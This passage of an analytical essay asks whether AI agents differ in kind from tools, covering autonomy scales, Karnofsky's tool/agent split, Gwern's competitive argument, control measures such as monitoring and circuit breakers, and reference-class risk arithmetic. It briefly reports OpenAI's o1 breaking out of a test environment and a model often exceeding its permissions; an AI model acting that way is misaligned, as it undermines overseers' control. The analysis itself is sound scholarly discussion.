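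Someone can accept that agency is a spectrum and still think the difference between an agent and a tool matters. *AGI isn't just a technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, places a chess program low on the spectrum and people at the top, because people make long-range plans with subgoals. It still sees a "huge difference" between something that decides and plans to kill you and something that kills you by accident or misuse. The post also says that no existing AI makes new plans for long-range goals. That is out of date, because coding agents now plan and revise long jobs, although their users still set the goals.

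Critics of the claim of a break sometimes make the opposite mistake of treating gradual arrival as proof that nothing unusual is arriving. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compared AI to earlier general-purpose technologies. A year later, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, objected to its inferring continuity with the past from gradual effects, and "normal" from continuity. The objection is sound, because the speed at which a technology spreads is a fact about its adoption, and a very strange technology could spread slowly.

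### The empty region

The best way to repair Harari's claim is to base it on a combination of properties rather than a single one. The claim would then be that AI is the first technology to combine high autonomy, broad generality and complex goals.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales illustrate this. The ratings for AlphaGo, the Waymo car and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are their own. The other two rows apply their scales to a thermostat and to Claude Code, whose generality rating is uncertain.

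| Machine | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, keeping a room warm | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| AlphaGo | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Code, on a schedule | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Suppose the region requires scores of at least 4 for autonomy, 4 for goal complexity and 3 for generality. Claude Code running on a schedule is the only one of these examples inside it. No machine from before AI comes close, because the ones that acted on their own all had simple goals and narrow tasks.

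A gap in a graded scale can be a real break even if machines that would fill it are possible. Cats and dogs descend from a common ancestor through a long series of animals, each much like its parents. People can easily tell a cat from a dog because the animals in between are dead. A claim about the *first* agent depends on which machines people actually built, so the mere possibility of a machine halfway between a thermostat and Claude Code doesn't refute it.

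But filling an empty region is weak evidence of a break on its own. Four dimensions with six levels each allow 1,296 combinations, and most of them must be empty at any time. The first camera phone also filled an empty region. Anyone defending the claim of a break has to explain why this particular combination deserves a name.

Each kind of older machine had a built-in limit. A faulty thermostat can overheat a house but cannot empty a bank account, because it controls only heating. An ordinary computer program can do almost anything, but a person had to specify the steps. A machine that works out its own steps for almost any task, without anyone approving them, has neither limit. If that is right, the combination of these properties could be more dangerous than one would expect from considering each separately. Nobody has yet measured whether harm rises faster when they occur together, so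 this argument is only a reason to study the combination.

The reply is that anyone who makes this repair has conceded the continuum. The Waymo car misses the region by one level of generality, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet misses it by one level of autonomy, so moving either threshold by one level would change which machines count as agents. Switching Claude Code to Manual mode would also take it out of the region. "Agent, not tool" now summarises several measurements, much as "heatwave" summarises a run of temperatures. Forecasters find "heatwave" useful, but anyone who disputes whether one occurred has to check the temperatures.

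What survives is a narrower and more defensible statement: some recent AI systems, in some settings, combine abilities that no earlier machine combined.

### Tools that could stay tools

A system's position on the scale may change. If every AI tool is likely to become an agent, a low rating today gives little reassurance about next year. People were arguing about this long before AI agents were on sale.

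Karnofsky (2012), then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worried about AI far more capable than people. The institute assumed that such an AI would pursue a goal, so it prioritised giving the AI a safe one. Karnofsky asked why the AI needed to pursue anything. Google Maps is much better than a person at planning routes, but it only scores the possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to decide, so it has no reason to trick anyone.

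Karnofsky described the difference as two short programs:

- **A tool** calculates which action would do best by some measure, given the data it has. It then explains the calculation to a person, including the likely results and the alternatives.
- **An agent** makes the same calculation and then carries out the action.

Where programmers can separate calculating from acting, they can choose whether a program acts on its results or only displays them, and the two versions differ only in the last instruction. Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, answered aloud on television, but it could just as well have displayed its leading answers with a score for each.

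Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents is sharp, but it does not support the claim that AI differs in kind from earlier machines, because it separates two settings of one machine. On the ten-level list from 1978, his tool is at about levels 2 to 4 and his agent is at level 7 or above. By his definition, a thermostat that only displayed "turn the heating on" would be a tool, while an ordinary thermostat, which switches the heating on itself, would be an agent.

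Karnofsky also allowed for degrees of autonomy. A tool that needed more data would recommend how to collect it. Once people had seen that a particular step of review worked as intended, they could let the AI skip it, one field at a time. One objection is that somebody would build an agent anyway to gain power. Karnofsky answered that a programmer that reckless would not install a carefully designed safe goal either, and that security measures against launching unsafe agents would be a better response.

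He thought tools should be the default picture of advanced AI because nearly all software worked that way. This has not held up as a forecast, since companies now sell agents, and even a request for information often leads a model to search the web and run code before it answers. It has lasted better as a point about design, because a user can still make Claude Code ask before every edit.

### Competition and the slowest step

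In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argued that tool AIs are unstable, giving one economic reason and one technical reason.

The economic reason starts from Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that a step that stays slow limits how much faster the whole process can get. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, improving the rest can never make it more than twice as fast. The pressure to remove the person therefore grows as the AI gets faster. Suppose an AI takes nine minutes over a job and a person takes one minute to approve it. Removing the approval saves 10% of the time. If a better AI does its part in 54 seconds and the approval still takes a minute, removing it saves 53%.

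Gwern supported this with the history of "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, weaker players did well by choosing among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, people's contribution had shrunk to preparing openings. They were losing games mostly through their own mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, so their veto over the computer's moves had become a liability in this setting.

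Users also want results more than advice. Someone who asks for a route wants to reach the destination and would prefer not to have to drive there. A tool's advice also changes the world if enough people follow it. When thousands of drivers take the same shortcut, traffic patterns change, and choosing the best route for each driver can make everyone's journey slower.

The technical reason is that acting helps a system learn. A system that chooses which data to examine, which experiment to run or how long to think can get better answers with less effort than one that takes whatever it receives. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool. The agent can always choose to only answer questions, as a tool does, and it can do better where acting helps.

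That proof depends, as the essay says, on the agent having learned when acting is unhelpful, which the six agents in *Agents of Chaos* had not learned. The technical argument also uses the word "action" very broadly. It counts a neural network's focusing on one part of a picture as an action, though this choice is made inside a calculation and changes nothing outside the computer. A system could make thousands of such choices and still present its conclusion to a person for approval. The argument explains convincingly why good AI needs freedom to search and experiment, but less convincingly why it needs freedom to spend money.

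*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a newer version of the argument. It claims that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whether or not its makers want a docile tool, and cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. OpenAI's later tests of whether models exceed their permissions are mixed evidence for that claim. GPT-5.6 Sol often exceeded them, but the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did, so the behaviour did not increase with ability, at least in those tests.

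### Control between approval and absence

Narayanan and Kapoor partly agreed with the economic argument. They wrote that if a person must approve every decision, either the person starts approving them without real review or a less careful competitor wins. They also called handing whole tasks to AI "an ever-present temptation".

They disagreed about what follows. They expected capability to keep growing, but held that people decide how much power to change its surroundings a system gets. Autonomy therefore remains a design choice at any level of ability. Approving everything and trusting the AI completely are only the two extremes. In between, a company can:

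- audit the system before release and at intervals afterwards;
- monitor it and step in when its behaviour departs from what they expected;
- give it access only to what the task needs;
- install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety threshold;
- make its actions reversible.

Claude Code's auto mode combines monitoring with a circuit breaker.

They expected the market to favour control, because a system that makes expensive mistakes is bad business. Their main example was self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and closed, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. They also discussed Tesla, whose result was still open. Four companies are a small sample, but the mechanism is plausible because people know which company's car was involved in a crash.

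The same mechanism fails when harm is hard to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor gave the example of social media, where competition pushed companies towards feeds that rely more on recommendation algorithms. Researchers still dispute how much damage these feeds have done, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expected some uses of AI to resemble cars and others social media.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's supporting predictions now looks weaker. They expected that AI would not outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, which would make control easier. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that giving to charity is a poor test, because people often do it willingly.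 Still, a person who supervises a very persuasive system is a less reliable safeguard than they assumed.

They also excluded military AI, so they don't answer the economic argument for agents where it is strongest. A crew with seconds to stop a missile cannot approve each shot, and an enemy won't delay an attack until an audit is finished.

So far, the shift towards agents seems neither inevitable nor freely chosen. Experienced users of Claude Code turn off the requirement to approve its actions about twice as often as new users do. But Mercedes went back from SAE level 3 to level 2 in the United States, and California took Waymo's cars off its freeways. Autonomy seems to increase fastest where mistakes do little harm and a machine can check the work, and slowest where a mistake can kill someone and lead to a lawsuit.

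According to a comment on *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, Narayanan said he would change his mind if a general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. OpenAI's and Meta's agents are at least close to that description, but whether they work is arguable, given how often the models behind them still make mistakes.

### What the record of earlier technologies is worth

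Whether AI differs in kind from earlier technologies matters most for prediction. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, sets out the reassuring argument that people have survived many powerful technologies, including arms races. Harari replies that those technologies were tools. If he is only partly right, it is unclear how much reassurance the history still offers.

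A toy calculation can show the logic. Suppose there have been 50 comparable technologies and none caused a catastrophe. The rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the 18th century, estimates the chance of an event next time from how often it has happened so far:

chance = (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Here *n* is the number of past cases and *s* is the number in which the event occurred. The rule starts by treating every chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This has the same effect as adding two imaginary cases, one with a catastrophe and one without. For 50 cases and no catastrophes, the answer is 1/52, or about 2%.

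If AI differs enough from those technologies that each should count as only a fraction *w* of a full case, the chance becomes 1 / (50*w* + 2). The last column repeats the calculation with a more optimistic starting assumption, equivalent to 100 imaginary cases of which one was a catastrophe.

| How much each past case counts | Effective cases | Chance, starting from 1/2 | Chance, starting from 1/100 |
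|---|---|---|---|
| Fully | 50 | 1/52 (1.9%) | 1/150 (0.7%) |
| One half | 25 | 1/27 (3.7%) | 1/125 (0.8%) |
| One fifth | 10 | 1/12 (8.3%) | 1/110 (0.9%) |
| One fiftieth | 1 | 1/3 (33%) | 1/101 (1.0%) |
| Not at all | 0 | 1/2 (50%) | 1/100 (1.0%) |

If the record gets a weight of one fifth, the chance is over four times as high as with full weight, but the record still lowers it a long way from one half. A difference of degree therefore reduces the record's weight, but not to zero.

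The bottom row shows a complete break, where no earlier technology counts and the answer stays at its starting value, 1/2 or 1/100. Rejecting the whole record removes one reason for thinking AI safe, but showing that AI is dangerous would take other evidence.

The weights need not be equal either. Suppose 40 of the technologies did nothing until someone used them and count as a tenth of a case each, while the other ten acted by themselves and count as half a case each. That makes nine effective cases and a chance of 1/11. On this approach, automatic weapons and industrial control systems are better evidence about AI than the printing press is, though the press is the usual comparison.

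A weight needs a reason why the difference would affect the outcome. AI is more general than an autopilot, but this justifies a discount only if generality makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to stop. Researchers could test this on smaller harms, which are common enough to count. If unsupervised machines have had about the same accident rates as supervised ones doing similar work, autonomy alone is a poor reason for a discount. If accidents became more serious as machines took on more kinds of task, generality is a better reason. Researchers cannot read the weight directly from autonomy levels, because nobody has measured the distance between them. It also helps to choose the weight before seeing how it affects the answer.

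None of these figures estimates the risk from AI. The number 50 is invented, and a historian could get 10 or 500 by grouping inventions differently. "Catastrophe" is not defined here, and the probability is not tied to any time period. Many technologies depend on one another, so they are not independent trials. The record is also biased, because nobody would be alive to count a technology that had killed everyone.

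Serious attempts have the same problem on a larger scale. Freitas-Groff (2023) compared several reference classes for AGI and found that the starting estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the classes were interpreted and combined. Estimates of the chance that AGI would control the resources people now control ranged from 5% to 60%. Freitas-Groff concluded that the risk is more than speculation, but that most of the reference classes do not make doom more likely than not.

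In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor reject such numbers altogether, arguing that estimates from past cases fail because AI has no suitable reference class. Yet they rely on electricity and computers to predict that AI will spread over decades, much as Harari relies on the railways. These positions can be consistent, because history has many examples of technologies spreading at different speeds but none of a technology ending civilisation.
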